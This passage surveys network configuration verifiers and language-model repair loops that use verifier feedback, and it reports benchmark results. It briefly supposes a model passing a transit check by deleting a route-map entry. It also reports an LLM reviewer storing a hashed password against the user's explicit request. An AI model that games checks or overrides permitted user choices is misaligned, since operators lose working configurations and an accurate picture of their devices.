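where d is the largest number of hops on any path and R is the largest number of rules on any router.

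A check that takes minutes is too slow for a network whose rules change all the time. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) checks each rule before it reaches the device. It works in software-defined networks, where a central program called the controller sends forwarding rules to all switches. VeriFlow sits between the controller and the switches and divides packets into equivalence classes, which are sets of packets that every device treats alike. Suppose a switch has rules for 11.1.0.0/16 and 12.1.0.0/16, and the controller adds one for 11.0.0.0/8. The new rule overlaps only the first, and together they produce three classes: the addresses inside 11.1.0.0/16, the part of 11.0.0.0/8 below that block, and the part above it.

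VeriFlow ignores the rule for 12.1.0.0/16 because the change cannot affect it. For each of the three classes, VeriFlow builds a graph with an arrow from each device to the next hop and searches it for loops and dead ends. The operator chooses whether a violation blocks the new rule or only raises an alarm.

VeriFlow takes hundreds of microseconds to check a change. In the update traces that Khurshid and colleagues replayed, about 99% of changes affected fewer than ten classes of packets. A link failure can affect many more, and the controller may then have to install new rules before VeriFlow has finished checking them.

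### Simulating the routing protocols

Both methods need forwarding rules as input. In the company's network, these rules do not exist until the routers have exchanged routes, and by then the new configuration is already running. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, by Fogel, Fung and colleagues, introduced Batfish, a tool that solves this problem by computing the rules from the configuration files.

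The user supplies the files and describes a situation, including the neighbours' announcements and any failed links. The calculation has four steps:

1. Batfish parses each vendor's syntax into a common format.
2. It simulates the routing protocols. Each simulated router applies its import rules, picks the best routes and exports them, until the routes no longer change.
3. It converts the resulting routes and the ACLs into forwarding rules.
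4. It follows sets of packets through these rules and, if the property fails, returns a packet that violates it.

Engineers can therefore ask what would happen if a link failed, without touching a real router. But each run covers only the situation they describe. Suppose the company adds a second link to Provider A on a new router, R3:

```
! Router R3, second link to Provider A
route-map FROM-A permit 10
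router bgp 100
 neighbor 192.0.2.5 remote-as 64501
 neighbor 192.0.2.5 route-map FROM-A in
 neighbor 10.0.0.2 remote-as 100
 neighbor 10.0.0.2 send-community
```

The engineer has forgotten the line "set community 100:1 additive" in the route map, so R3 accepts Provider A's routes without tagging them.

In the simulation, Provider A announces 104.20.0.0/20 on both links, and Provider B does not announce it. R2 receives a tagged route from R1 and an untagged one from R3. If R2 prefers the route from R1, perhaps because R1 is closer, the route map TO-B rejects it, and the simulation shows no leak. The leak appears only when R2 uses the route from R3, for example after the link between Provider A and R1 fails.

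The engineer could simulate that failure too, but would have to think of it first. Simulating every case is not possible in a larger network, because forty links can fail in about a trillion combinations and the neighbours' possible announcements add many more cases.

### Asking a solver for a violation

Minesweeper, which Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*, presented, leaves the failures and announcements open. It translates the configuration into a logical formula N, whose solutions are the network's stable states, in which the routers have settled on their routes. The tool then adds the opposite of the desired property P and gives a constraint solver the formula

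N ∧ ¬P

Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, every stable state satisfies P.

Each announcement in N is a record with variables for its prefix length, local preference, tags and other attributes. A variable called "valid" is true if the announcement is present. Each link has a variable that is 1 if the link has failed, and the user can limit the search to at most k failures by adding

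Σ failed(x, y) ≤ k

For the company, let a1 and a3 be Provider A's announcements to R1 and R3, and let b be Provider B's announcement to R2, all for the same destination. If the links inside the company work, a simplified version of N is:

```
r1.valid  = a1.valid and link A-R1 is up
r1.tag    = true
r3.valid  = a3.valid and link A-R3 is up
r3.tag    = a3.tag
best      = the most preferred valid route among r1, r3 and b
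out.valid = best.valid and not best.tag
```

Here r1 and r3 are the routes that R2 receives from R1 and R3, and "out" is what R2 announces to Provider B. The field "tag" records whether a route carries 100:1. R1 always adds this tag, whereas R3 leaves the field as it was. Another field, "fromA", is true for r1 and r3 and false for b. The no-transit property forbids R2 from announcing a route from Provider A, so its opposite is

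out.valid ∧ best.fromA

The solver can choose any values for the announcements and links. One solution is:

| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
| Link between Provider A and R1 | Failed |
| Provider A's announcement to R3 | 104.20.0.0/20, without the tag 100:1 |
| Provider B's announcement to R2 | None |
| Best route on R2 | The untagged route from R3 |
| R2's announcement to Provider B | 104.20.0.0/20 |

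This is the leak the simulation missed, and the engineer did not have to guess which failure would cause it. Adding the forgotten line to R3 changes the fourth line of the formula to "r3.tag = true". Every route from Provider A then has the tag, but R2 announces only routes without it, so the formula has no solution.

Beckett and colleagues tested Minesweeper on 152 networks belonging to a large cloud provider, each with between 2 and 25 routers. They did not have the operators' specifications, so they checked four general properties and found 120 violations, even though the networks had been running for years:

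- In 67 cases, a neighbour could divert traffic meant for a router's management address, which engineers use to log in. The neighbour only had to announce the same address with a short enough path.
- In 29 cases, routers with the same role treated packets differently because one had an extra or missing ACL entry.
- In 24 cases, an ACL dropped traffic inside the network instead of at its edge. Most of these were wasteful but not serious.

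The diverted traffic best shows why a symbolic search is useful, because few engineers would think to test what happens when a neighbour announces the company's own management address.

Every check on these small networks took less than 1.5 seconds. For an artificial data centre with 405 routers, the slowest check took just under five minutes. Networks that use BGP between their own routers, as the company does, are harder to check because the formula needs an additional copy of its routing variables for each of these routers. Minesweeper cannot find leaks that occur only while routers are still exchanging routes, because N describes only stable states.

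### Proving a global property from local conditions

Lightyear, Tang and colleagues' verifier, avoids the network-wide formula by checking one filter at a time. The user has to supply invariants, conditions that routes must satisfy at each location. For the ban on announcing Provider A's routes to Provider B, these are:

- On the links from both providers, any route may arrive.
- On R1, R2, R3 and the connections between them, every route from Provider A carries the tag 100:1, or FromA(r) ⇒ 100:1 ∈ Comm(r).
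- On the link from R2 to Provider B, no route comes from Provider A, or ¬FromA(r).

Lightyear generates the checks from these invariants. Each check assumes that the invariant holds where a route comes from and tests whether it still holds after the filter. For R3's import filter, every route r that arrives from Provider A must satisfy

r′ = Import(r) ⇒ r′ = Reject ∨ (FromA(r′) ⇒ 100:1 ∈ Comm(r′))

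In words, R3 must either reject the route or make sure that it has the tag. The full set of checks gives these results:

| Filter | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1, import from Provider A | Accepted routes carry 100:1 | Passes |
| R3, import from Provider A | Accepted routes carry 100:1 | Fails for 104.20.0.0/20 without a tag |
| R2, import from Provider B | Routes from Provider A carry 100:1 | Passes, because these routes are not from Provider A |
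| Filters between R1, R2 and R3 | Tagged routes from Provider A keep 100:1 | Passes |
| R2, export to Provider B | Routes with 100:1 do not pass | Passes |

The failed check identifies R3 and its route map. Minesweeper's counterexample is harder to interpret because it involves a failed link, R2's choice of route and an announcement by R2, whose own filters are correct. The engineer still has to trace the route back to R3.

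If all checks pass, the global property follows by induction. Routes from Provider A receive the tag on entry, every filter inside the company preserves it, and R2 rejects tagged routes at the exit. The proof holds even if links fail. It also holds while routers are still exchanging routes, a case Minesweeper does not cover.

Batfish can answer similar questions about a single route map, and Mondal and colleagues used it this way to check GPT-4's no-transit configurations. But an engineer who chooses the questions may leave one out, such as whether the internal filters preserve the tag. Lightyear generates all the checks the proof requires.

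The user's invariants can also be wrong. Suppose the engineer deliberately uses the tag 100:5 on R3 and makes R2 reject both tags. Nothing leaks, but the check on R3 still fails because the invariant allows only 100:1. The user would have to change the invariant to allow either tag. Tang and colleagues went through several rounds of this with a cloud provider's operators. For each failed check, they asked the operators whether the configuration or the invariant was wrong.

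That network had hundreds of routers and tens of thousands of BGP connections. Lightyear checked whether the network would ever accept 11 kinds of bad route from its peers, such as routes with invalid AS paths, and found 11 configuration errors. None had an immediate effect, but a failure or a new announcement could have triggered them. Checking one property across the whole network took at most 15 minutes. In another check, Lightyear found a router using a tag that was missing from the provider's records, a mismatch that could have redirected some traffic.

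The number of checks grows linearly with the number of connections, and after a change to one router, only that router's checks need repeating. Tang and colleagues compared the two tools on artificial networks in which every router had a BGP connection to every other. Lightyear verified a network of 100 routers in 5.5 minutes, while Minesweeper had not finished verifying a network of 40 routers after two hours. This layout is particularly unfavourable to Minesweeper because of the additional copies it needs.

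The company also needs its own prefix, 203.0.113.0/24, to reach Provider B. To verify that a required route arrives, the user gives Lightyear a path, here from R1 through R2 to Provider B, and conditions the route must meet along that path. The checks must show that no filter on the path rejects the route and that no other route for the same prefix could replace it and then fail to reach Provider B.

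The company's configuration fails this last requirement even with the tag restored on R3. FROM-A accepts every route, so if Provider A itself announced 203.0.113.0/24, R1 would accept the route and tag it with 100:1. If R2 chose the tagged route, TO-B would reject it. R2 would normally choose the company's own route because its AS path is shorter, but the check does not account for such preferences. The engineer can satisfy the requirement by making FROM-A reject the company's own prefix on R1 and R3. The guarantee then holds as long as the links on the chosen path work.

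Newer work aims to find the faulty line without needing invariants from the user. *Diagnosing and Repairing Distributed Routing Configurations Using Selective Symbolic Simulation* (2026) presents S2Sim, which derives conditions that would guarantee a correct version of the configuration. It then uses symbolic simulation to find which of them the actual configuration violates.

### Using the old configuration as the specification

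Writing properties takes effort, and a verifier does not check what nobody has written down. If a change should leave the network's behaviour as it was, the old configuration can serve as the specification. Campion, which Tang, Kakarla and colleagues published in 2021, compares two router configurations in this way. Mondal and colleagues used it to check a translation from Cisco to Juniper and describe three kinds of difference that it reports:

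- A component exists in only one version, such as a route map for a particular neighbour.
- A number differs, such as an OSPF link cost of 1 in one version and 0 in the other.
- A route map or ACL treats some routes or packets differently. Campion gives the policy, the prefixes and the lines responsible.

A prefix list in the Cisco configuration permitted 1.2.3.0/24 with the condition "ge 24", which extends the match to every smaller block inside that prefix. GPT-4 usually left this condition out of the translation. The translation would therefore reject a route for 1.2.3.0/25 that the original configuration would accept. A test that used only the /24 would not reveal this difference.

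Minesweeper can compare two whole networks by combining two copies of the formula, giving both the same announcements and searching for a difference in behaviour. It can also compare a network with itself after a single link failure. The user does not need to specify which routers should be able to reach each other, because any change in reachability after one failure is suspicious. None of the 152 networks had such a change.

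A comparison cannot find an error that both versions share. If the engineer forgot the tag on R3 a year ago, Campion will not report its absence today. Most changes are also meant to alter something, so operators need to separate the intended differences from regressions.

Relational verification does this by specifying the change itself. In Rela, a tool from 2024, the operator describes how certain paths should change between two versions of a network and requires everything else to stay the same. Suppose the company wants to move its traffic for 104.20.0.0/20 from Provider A to Provider B. For each destination d, the requirement is

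- if d is in 104.20.0.0/20: path_old(d) leaves through Provider A and path_new(d) leaves through Provider B
- otherwise: path_new(d) = path_old(d)

A specification of the new network alone would have to list every path that should not change, which most operators could not do. Rela instead compares forwarding paths in two particular states of the network, so it would not reveal the missing tag on R3 if the leak occurs only after a link failure that neither state includes.

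### Networks with ten thousand switches

Large data centres have been too big for most of these tools. In *S2*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe one with more than 16,000 switches from at least five vendors. Each switch has about 10,000 lines of configuration, and the network holds roughly 500 million routes. After two hours, Batfish had not finished computing even the IPv4 routes. The network needs checking because several generations of its design run side by side and engineers sometimes edit settings by hand.

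The verifier S2 divides Batfish's work among several servers, each of which simulates some of the switches. When a simulated switch sends a route to one on another server, a helper program passes it on. Dividing the work was not enough by itself. With 8,000 switches, a server needed about 86 of its 100 gigabytes of memory, and with 10,125 switches, all the servers ran out.

S2 therefore also divides the prefixes into groups. Routers mostly compute routes for different prefixes independently, so S2 can process one group, write the results to disk and start on the next. It must keep prefixes together when one depends on another, for example when a router combines several into one announcement. With 16 logical servers, S2 verified networks with 10,000 switches and a billion routes within two hours. Batfish could handle about 2,000 switches on one such server.

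S2 reuses Batfish's parsers and router models with about 500 lines changed, so it also inherits any errors in them. It allows simulation of larger networks, but each run still covers only one situation. According to Wang and colleagues, verifiers that analyze all link failures at once are often limited to networks of hundreds of switches.

SpecLens (Zhang et al., 2026) calculates how much freedom each line of a verified configuration has to change. It handled a network of 1,280 routers in 25 minutes. On the configuration of Internet2, an American research network, it took 10 minutes and found that only about 2% of the configuration's locations affected a given property. SpecLens is this fast because it analyzes only the stable state produced by a simulation. Edits within its limits preserve that state, but the limits may also exclude harmless edits that would lead to a different acceptable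 state.

### Which errors each method finds

The table assumes that each tool's model of the routers is accurate.

| | Header Space Analysis, VeriFlow | Batfish, S2 | Minesweeper | Lightyear | Campion, Rela |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification needed** | A property of packets | A property and a situation to simulate | A property of stable states | A property of routes, with local invariants | The old version; for Rela, also the intended change |
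| **Loop in the forwarding rules** | Found | Found in the simulated situation | Found | Missed, because it checks only routes | Rela finds it if it is new |
| **Wrong ACL entry** | Found if it violates the property | Found if it violates the property in the simulated situation | Found if it violates the property | Missed | Campion finds it if the old entry was different |
| **Missing tag on R3** | Missed, because announcements are not forwarding rules | Found only if the simulation triggers the leak | Found, with a failure or announcement that causes the leak | Found, and traced to R3 | Campion finds it if the old version had the tag |
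| **Leak while routers are still exchanging routes** | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed, unless Campion finds the difference that causes it |
| **Own prefix not announced, and no property requires it** | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Campion finds it if the old version announced the prefix |

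## Using verifier feedback to correct configurations

A verifier can report that R3 accepts Provider A's routes without tagging them, but someone still has to add the missing line. A language model can do this in a loop with the verifier. The model writes a configuration, the verifier checks it, and software turns any violation into a new prompt for the model. The loop stops when every check passes. If the model runs out of attempts first, an engineer takes over.

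A configuration that passes verification satisfies M(C) ⊆ S for the properties checked, no matter how many earlier drafts were wrong. The model can therefore make mistakes, as long as it uses the feedback to correct them.

### The first experiments with GPT-4

Mondal and colleagues introduced this loop for router configuration in 2023. They planned a system called CoSynth but did not build it. They had no access to GPT-4's API, so they pasted the automatically generated prompts into ChatGPT by hand.

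Verifier output is often cryptic, so a short Python script rewrote it in English by filling in templates. For the translation from Cisco to Juniper, it had templates for syntax errors and for the three kinds of difference that Campion reports:

| Class | What the prompt told GPT-4 | Corrected | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | The invalid line | Missing local AS number, invalid prefix lists | |
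| Structural mismatch | A neighbour has an import route map in the original but not in the translation | Missing or extra route maps | |
| Attribute difference | An OSPF link has cost 1 in the original and 0 in the translation | Link costs, passive interfaces | |
| Policy difference | The original accepts a route for 1.2.3.0/25 and the translation rejects it | A wrong MED value | Prefix lengths, redistribution into BGP |

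Errors in the first two classes were handled first because they can hide errors in the other two. GPT-4 corrected six of the eight kinds of error. The other two were policy differences, for which the prompt described a symptom but not its cause. When the translation redistributed too many routes into BGP, GPT-4 usually changed nothing. It fixed this after a human told it to add the condition "from bgp" to the routing policies. For the missing "ge 24" in the prefix list, it sometimes invented a notation, "1.2.3.0/24-32", that Juniper's prefix lists do not allow.

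Corrections also caused new errors, and some errors that GPT-4 had already fixed came back. Mondal and colleagues therefore rechecked the whole configuration after every change.

They measured the saving in human work as "leverage":

L = automated prompts / human prompts

One translation run took 20 automated prompts and 2 human ones, so L, the ratio of automated to human prompts, was 10. A run for the no-transit policy took 12 and 2, so L was 6. L can fall even when a run goes better. If GPT-4 had needed only four automated prompts for the translation, L would have been 2. The two human prompts in each run are more informative, because an engineer who understood the error still had to step in.

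### Feedback that points to the faulty line

For the no-transit policy, Mondal and colleagues used a star-shaped network. A central router served a customer and connected to other routers, each with its own internet provider. The researchers first gave GPT-4 the goal for the whole network. It proposed filtering routes by AS path, and also blocking the providers' prefixes at the central router. When the researchers replied with an example of a packet that violated the policy, as the verifier Minesweeper might, GPT-4 switched back and forth between incorrect strategies.

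Results improved once each router had its own policy. The central router had to tag routes on entry and use those tags to reject them on exit, so the feedback could identify the route map that failed to tag or reject routes correctly.

The missing tag on R3 shows why this helps. In English, Minesweeper's counterexample would be, "If the link between Provider A and R1 fails, R2 announces 104.20.0.0/20 to Provider B." A model might respond by making R2 reject 104.20.0.0/20. This removes the counterexample, but all of Provider A's other prefixes can still leak through R3, and the next counterexample would involve one of them. Lightyear's failed check would become, "On R3, the route map FROM-A accepts 104.20.0.0/20 without adding 100:1," and the obvious response is to add the tag.

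Local feedback requires someone to first divide the goal among the routers, which the researchers did in this study. Local feedback also wasn't always enough. Even with a counterexample from Batfish, GPT-4 could not repair the filter that matched only routes with all four tags until a human asked for a separate entry for each tag. The other human prompt concerned "neighbor" commands outside the BGP section, an error that Batfish detected but reported too vaguely for GPT-4 to fix.

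*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes GraphCue, a system for software-defined networks that turns verifier findings into instructions for the model. If an interface is missing, the next prompt asks the model to attach it. If neighbours fail to connect, the prompt asks for a neighbour definition with the required parameters. If a destination is unreachable, it asks for a change to the addresses or the redistribution rules. The model does not have to diagnose the fault, but the templated instruction can be wrong, because an ACL may also be what makes a destination unreachable.

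Two studies outside networking isolate the effect of the feedback's content by keeping the model and the task the same. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, had Gemini 3 Flash write regular expressions, patterns that describe a set of strings much as a prefix list describes a set of prefixes. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested answers about which actions a machine must take under its written requirements. The table gives the share of tasks solved:

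| Feedback after a wrong answer | Regular expressions | Machine requirements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 55.4% |
| A general request to correct the answer | 27% | 58.5% |
| The number of failed tests | 23% | not tested |
| The violated requirement | not tested | 80.0% |
| Counterexamples | 90% | 98.5%, together with the violated requirement |

The regular-expression study had only 30 tasks, but the gap between 23% and 90% is too large to be due to chance. Being told only that an answer was wrong barely helped in either study.

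These results seem to conflict with GPT-4's confusion over the network-wide counterexample. A likely explanation is that a regular expression is a single line, so any counterexample points to it, whereas a leak at R2 can originate in any router that handled the route. Current models may also be better at tracing such a leak than GPT-4 was in early 2023.

### Repairing large networks in one attempt

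The networks in the GPT-4 experiments were tiny. Cornetto, the benchmark from *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, has 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 nodes and an average of about 16,000 lines of configuration. Its software adds up to eight faults, chosen from 27 types, to a working network. For example, it may give a BGP neighbour the wrong AS number or put a deny-all rule at the top of an ACL. On average, the faults change less than half a percent of the lines, but they can break almost half of the network's specifications.

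A specification here is a statement such as "router A can reach prefix P" or "traffic from A to P passes through B". The software derives all the specifications from the working network. The model receives the network map, the broken configuration and the list of violated specifications, and must propose a set of edits without seeing whether they work.

Two scores describe the result. Let F be the number of violated specifications that the edits restore, U the number that stay violated, and R the number of previously satisfied specifications that the edits break. Then

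fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

Suppose a network violates ten specifications. One model restores eight of them but breaks six others, so its fix score is 8/16 = 50% and its regression rate is 6/16 = 37.5%. A second model restores six and breaks none, so its fix score is 60% and its regression rate is zero. The second model does better on both measures even though it restored fewer of the violated specifications.

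Nine models took the test. The table shows the four with the most complete repairs, meaning that the model restored every specification and broke none:

| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Completely repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus completely repaired almost the same share of networks, but Claude's repairs did less damage. For an operator who installs repairs without much review, that matters more than GPT-5.2's higher fix score.

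When a network had several faults, models often repaired one and stopped. They also did worse on larger networks, but they usually did better when given the whole network's configuration than when given only the faulty files. The fault-free files may help because models can compare them with the faulty ones or see what neighbouring routers require.

### Letting the agent call the verifier

A model that stops after the first fault might continue if a verifier listed what was still broken. Several of the same researchers tested this in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026). They turned four models into agents that could open individual router files, edit them and submit the result. In some runs, the agents could also call Batfish to list which specifications were restored, still violated or newly broken. Another tool let them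 undo all edits since the last successful check.

For GPT-5 mini, the results on the 231 networks were:

| Setup | Maximum steps | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Agent without verifier | 30 | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Agent with verifier | 10 | 28.5% | 2.0% | $0.023 |
| Agent with verifier | 20 | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
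| Agent with verifier | 30 | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

Most of the drop in regressions came before the agent had verifier feedback. Having the agent read selected files and edit them step by step reduced the regression rate from 13.3% to 4.4%. With 30 steps, access to the verifier reduced it further to 1.3%, but the fix score also fell from 45.2% to 40.8%.

Fewer regressions alone should raise the fix score slightly, because R is in its denominator. GPT-5 mini must therefore have fixed fewer of the original violations. If the averages are treated as coming from a single network, the share it fixed, F/(F + U), fell from about 47% to about 41%. Asadli and colleagues suspect that the checks made the model more cautious.

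This trade-off may not be general. With the verifier, the fix score was 1.9 points lower at 30 steps than at 20. The researchers attribute this partly to chance, so chance could also explain some of the 4.4-point loss. In another test with the verifier, GPT-5 mini received the whole problem description at the start, so it did not need to use steps to find the relevant files. Its fix score rose to 49.1%, the highest of any setup, and its regression rate stayed at 1.3%. The verifier improved both measures for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, raising the fix score from 18.6% to 20.0% and lowering the regression rate from 5.6% to 2.9%.

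Neither GPT-5 mini nor Qwen3.5-9B is among the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model would probably repair more networks, but these results cannot show how much the verifier would help it.

The remaining regressions are avoidable. The agent's verifier performs the same check that determines the final score, so the agent could have found every regression before submitting. But agents called it only two or three times per network, and nothing forced them to act on the result. The surrounding software could run the check on every submission and, if it finds a regression, revert to the last version without one. The original broken configuration has no regressions by definition, so there is always a version to revert to. This would reduce the measured regression rate to zero but discard some useful partial repairs.

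Agents were also worse than single-answer models at explaining the faults. They found about as many of the real faults but listed more that did not exist, according to three language models that compared the explanations with the actual faults. An engineer who approves a repair should therefore rely more on the edits and the verifier's report than on the agent's explanation.

### A language model as the verifier

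A formal verifier needs a specification and a complete configuration, but a second language model can work directly from the request, even if the request is vague or comes with a hand-drawn network diagram. *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (Zilberman, Krief and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with two agents running on the same model. One agent changes the configuration and the network map, and the other reviews the changes and either approves them or sends back corrections.

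The tests used ten exercises based on Cisco certification material, each with several versions of the diagram. GPT-4o scored the results out of 100 against a list of required elements. With GPT-4.1-mini, a model that does not reason before answering, the reviewer raised the average score from 87.26 to 88.25. With o4-mini, which does reason, the average score fell by 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant.

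The gains were small partly because the reviewer approved 80% of solutions immediately. When it did ask for changes, the score improved in only 33% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 27% for o4-mini. Zilberman and colleagues then examined 32 cases in which the review had lowered the score:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The reviewer found a real problem but recommended the wrong correction | 10 |
| GPT-4o scored the two versions inconsistently | 8 |
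| The reviewer preferred stricter security to what the user had requested | 6 |
| The reviewer objected to something that was correct | 5 |
| The first agent lost correct settings while making the changes | 3 |

In 21 of the 32 cases, the reviewer's advice was at fault. In one example, the user explicitly asked for a plain-text password, but the system stored a hashed one for the sake of security. This may be better practice, but the operator then has a wrong idea of what is on the device.

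The eight inconsistent scores are a problem for the whole study, since noise from GPT-4o could account for part of a one-point gain. The researchers also did not load any configuration into a router or emulator, so the scores measure how convincing the configurations looked to another language model.

Formal verifiers also raise false alarms, as when Lightyear flagged the tag 100:5, but an engineer can correct the invariant and expect the same mistake not to recur. If the same model writes and reviews a configuration, its review may also repeat the misunderstandings it had when writing, and Clarify has this risk too.

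Checking a model's work against outside evidence can have a much larger effect. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè, 2026) describes TypoNet, in which a language model writes logical rules about how a network behaves. TypoNet checks each rule against evidence from the network, such as reachability measurements, and returns a counterexample if the rule fails. In an emulated network of 515 devices, each rule went through an average of 2.8 rounds of checking. The finished rules agreed with 97.4% of held-out network behaviour, compared with 41% without these checks. A solver, rather than the language model, then uses the rules to answer questions about the network.

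The reviewer in ReGeNet may be more useful for flagging bad drafts than for correcting them. The first drafts it approved scored higher, on average, than those it rejected. An operator could send rejected drafts to an engineer and ignore the reviewer's suggested changes. Zilberman and colleagues also propose combining a language model, which compares the configuration with the request, with Batfish, which checks what the configuration does.

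### Rules that apply to every request

Some errors recur so often that it makes sense to warn the model about them before its first draft. After GPT-4 had repeatedly omitted the word "additive", Mondal and colleagues added a standing instruction to use it. *MeshAgent* (Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) builds a system around this idea. Its language models write Python programs that analyse or change a graph of a network, for tasks such as planning data-centre capacity. The method could also apply to router configurations, which MeshAgent does not write.

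Each rule in MeshAgent consists of a sentence for the prompt and a short program that tests the result. When asked to remove a switch from a data centre, one model deleted the switch but left its ports in the graph, unconnected to anything. The rule "No isolated nodes are allowed" is meant to prevent this, and its test catches the error if it happens anyway, so the user does not have to mention the ports.

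Software derives the simplest rules, such as which kinds of equipment exist, from the graph. For the others, engineers supply about ten sample requests per application, with correct answers. When the model gets one wrong, a language model drafts a rule that would have prevented the error, and an engineer reviews it.

At run time, MeshAgent selects the rules relevant to a request. If the result fails a test, the model gets up to five attempts to correct it. The software then calculates a confidence score

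confidence = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · (1 − I/5)

where A measures how well the model's outputs agree with each other and I is the number of correction rounds. A result that never passes gets a score of zero. With A = 0.8 and three rounds, the score is 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.7 that the researchers used in their tests, so MeshAgent withholds the answer. The formula treats a long struggle as a warning sign even if the result eventually passes.

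MeshAgent solved 91% of 240 requests with an average of 14 rules, compared with 74% without rules. Of the answers it did not withhold, 98% were correct. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2 and DeepSeek-V3, all now old. In a separate study with 200 requests from 20 participants, mostly interns at a large network provider, it solved 85%, and 99% after Zhou and colleagues added rules based on the requests it had declined to answer. They measured the improvement on the same 200 requests, so 99% is probably too high an estimate for new ones.

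The rules themselves can be wrong, and because a rule applies to many requests, one mistake can do a lot of damage. Accuracy was less stable when no human reviewed the rules. Even a correct sentence can come with a faulty test. One published rule requires equipment to follow a fixed hierarchy, in which a chassis contains switches and a switch contains ports. As printed, its test works like this:

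```
for each "contains" link in the graph:
    if the link follows the hierarchy:
        return success
```

The test should report success only after checking every link, but it ends at the first correct one and never checks the rest. A model that receives feedback from this test may stop while its answer is still wrong.

### What repeated attempts cost

Running the language model cost about nine cents per network in the most expensive GPT-5 mini setup, far less than a few minutes of an engineer's time. Later correction attempts help less. In MeshAgent, most of the improvement came from the first round, and GPT-5 mini did not improve beyond 20 steps with the verifier. If a violation remains after several rounds, a more specific prompt from an engineer, like the one about "from bgp", is likely to help more than another automated attempt.

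Providing the specification is the larger burden. For translations and repairs, an earlier or intended version of the network can supply it. The loop is most attractive for these tasks because the verifier can compare everything the model changed with a known result. For a new goal, someone has to write the properties to check, and local feedback also requires a policy for each router.

Gaps in the specification matter more in a loop than in a single check, because the model keeps changing the configuration until the verifier accepts it. Suppose the company checks only the ban on transit. After a few failed attempts to repair the tags, the model could pass the check by deleting the empty entry 20 from TO-B, which would stop R2 from announcing anything to Provider B.

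Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy measured how often a result passes without being correct. For each of 30 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash found a regular expression that passed all 24 tests within seven attempts. Its revisions corrected 311 test results but broke 99 that had been right. The researchers then searched for more strings on which each expression was wrong and let the model correct the errors they found. After up to two rounds of this, seven of the 30 expressions still contained errors.

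## Why a configuration can pass verification and still be wrong

Like the regular expressions that passed every test, a verified configuration can still be wrong in cases that nobody checked. Verification shows only that the configuration's modeled behavior satisfies the properties somebody wrote down (M(C) ⊆ S). To ensure that the network meets the operator's goal, those properties must also capture the goal (S ⊆ G), the verifier's model must match the routers (R(C) = M(C)), and the devices must run the configuration that the verifier checked (D = C).

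### Configuration lines that no test touches

An engineer who writes checks for a large network can't easily tell what the checks leave out. *Test Coverage for Network Configurations* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) presents NetCov, a tool that marks each configuration line as tested or untested.

Some checks test a configuration line directly. For example, feeding a tagged route to the route map TO-B tests its entry 10. Other checks examine only a result, such as whether R2 has a route to 104.20.0.0/20. For these, NetCov works backwards from the route on R2 to the announcement that supplied it, and then to the route on R1 behind that announcement. It then reruns the route maps along the way on this route to find which entries match. In the company's network, the trace covers the connection between R1 and R2, the connection from R1 to Provider A, and the entry in FROM-A that accepted the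 route. It does not cover TO-B or any line on R3, because neither helped to produce the route on R2.

Xu and colleagues applied NetCov to Internet2 with three tests that earlier researchers had proposed. The tests check that routes with a certain tag never leave the network, that routers reject private addresses, and that routes from customers take precedence over those from peers and providers. Together they covered 26.1% of the lines that NetCov analyses. They exercised only one of the five clauses in an import policy that most outside neighbours share. Adding three tests aimed at such gaps raised coverage to 43%. Another 27.9% of the lines were dead code, such as policies that no connection uses, so the six tests covered about 60% of the lines that could have any effect.

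Computing coverage took 1.2 hours on the largest network in the study, about a tenth of the time the tests took. Engineers still have to write the additional tests, and NetCov ignores about a third of Internet2's lines, including those for IPv6 and device management.

If the company checked only the ban on transit, NetCov would report entry 20 of TO-B as untested. An engineer who asked what that entry was for would probably think of the company's own prefix and add the missing property. But NetCov can't mark a line that doesn't exist, so it wouldn't reveal that R3 lacks the "set community" line. A test can also cover a line while expecting the wrong result, which is why Xu and colleagues call high coverage necessary but not sufficient.

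Even a property that someone wrote down may not express what they meant. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts", which has at least four readings, depending on whether each set means all of its hosts or just some. With three offices and two servers, the strictest reading requires six working connections, and the weakest requires one.

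Batfish now offers narrower queries for specific tasks and, by default, skips packets that are unlikely to interest the user, such as those with forged source addresses. This prevents many false alarms, but a configuration can pass a check and still mishandle the skipped packets, which could matter to someone testing a firewall.

### Mining the specification from the network

Software can also derive properties from an existing configuration, which is called specification mining. The software simulates the network and keeps the statements that are true of it, such as which prefixes a router can or cannot reach and which other routers the traffic passes through. Config2Spec, a tool from 2020, does this, and Asadli and colleagues used it with Batfish to obtain the specifications for their repair tests. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, the mined statements also cover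 how many paths the traffic is spread over.

Mining requirements from the original configuration works for a benchmark, where that configuration is correct by definition. In a real network, mining would turn any errors in the configuration into requirements. According to Brown and colleagues, Batfish invariably finds errors and inconsistencies in configurations that have evolved over years, and engineers leave many of them in place because repairs carry their own risks.

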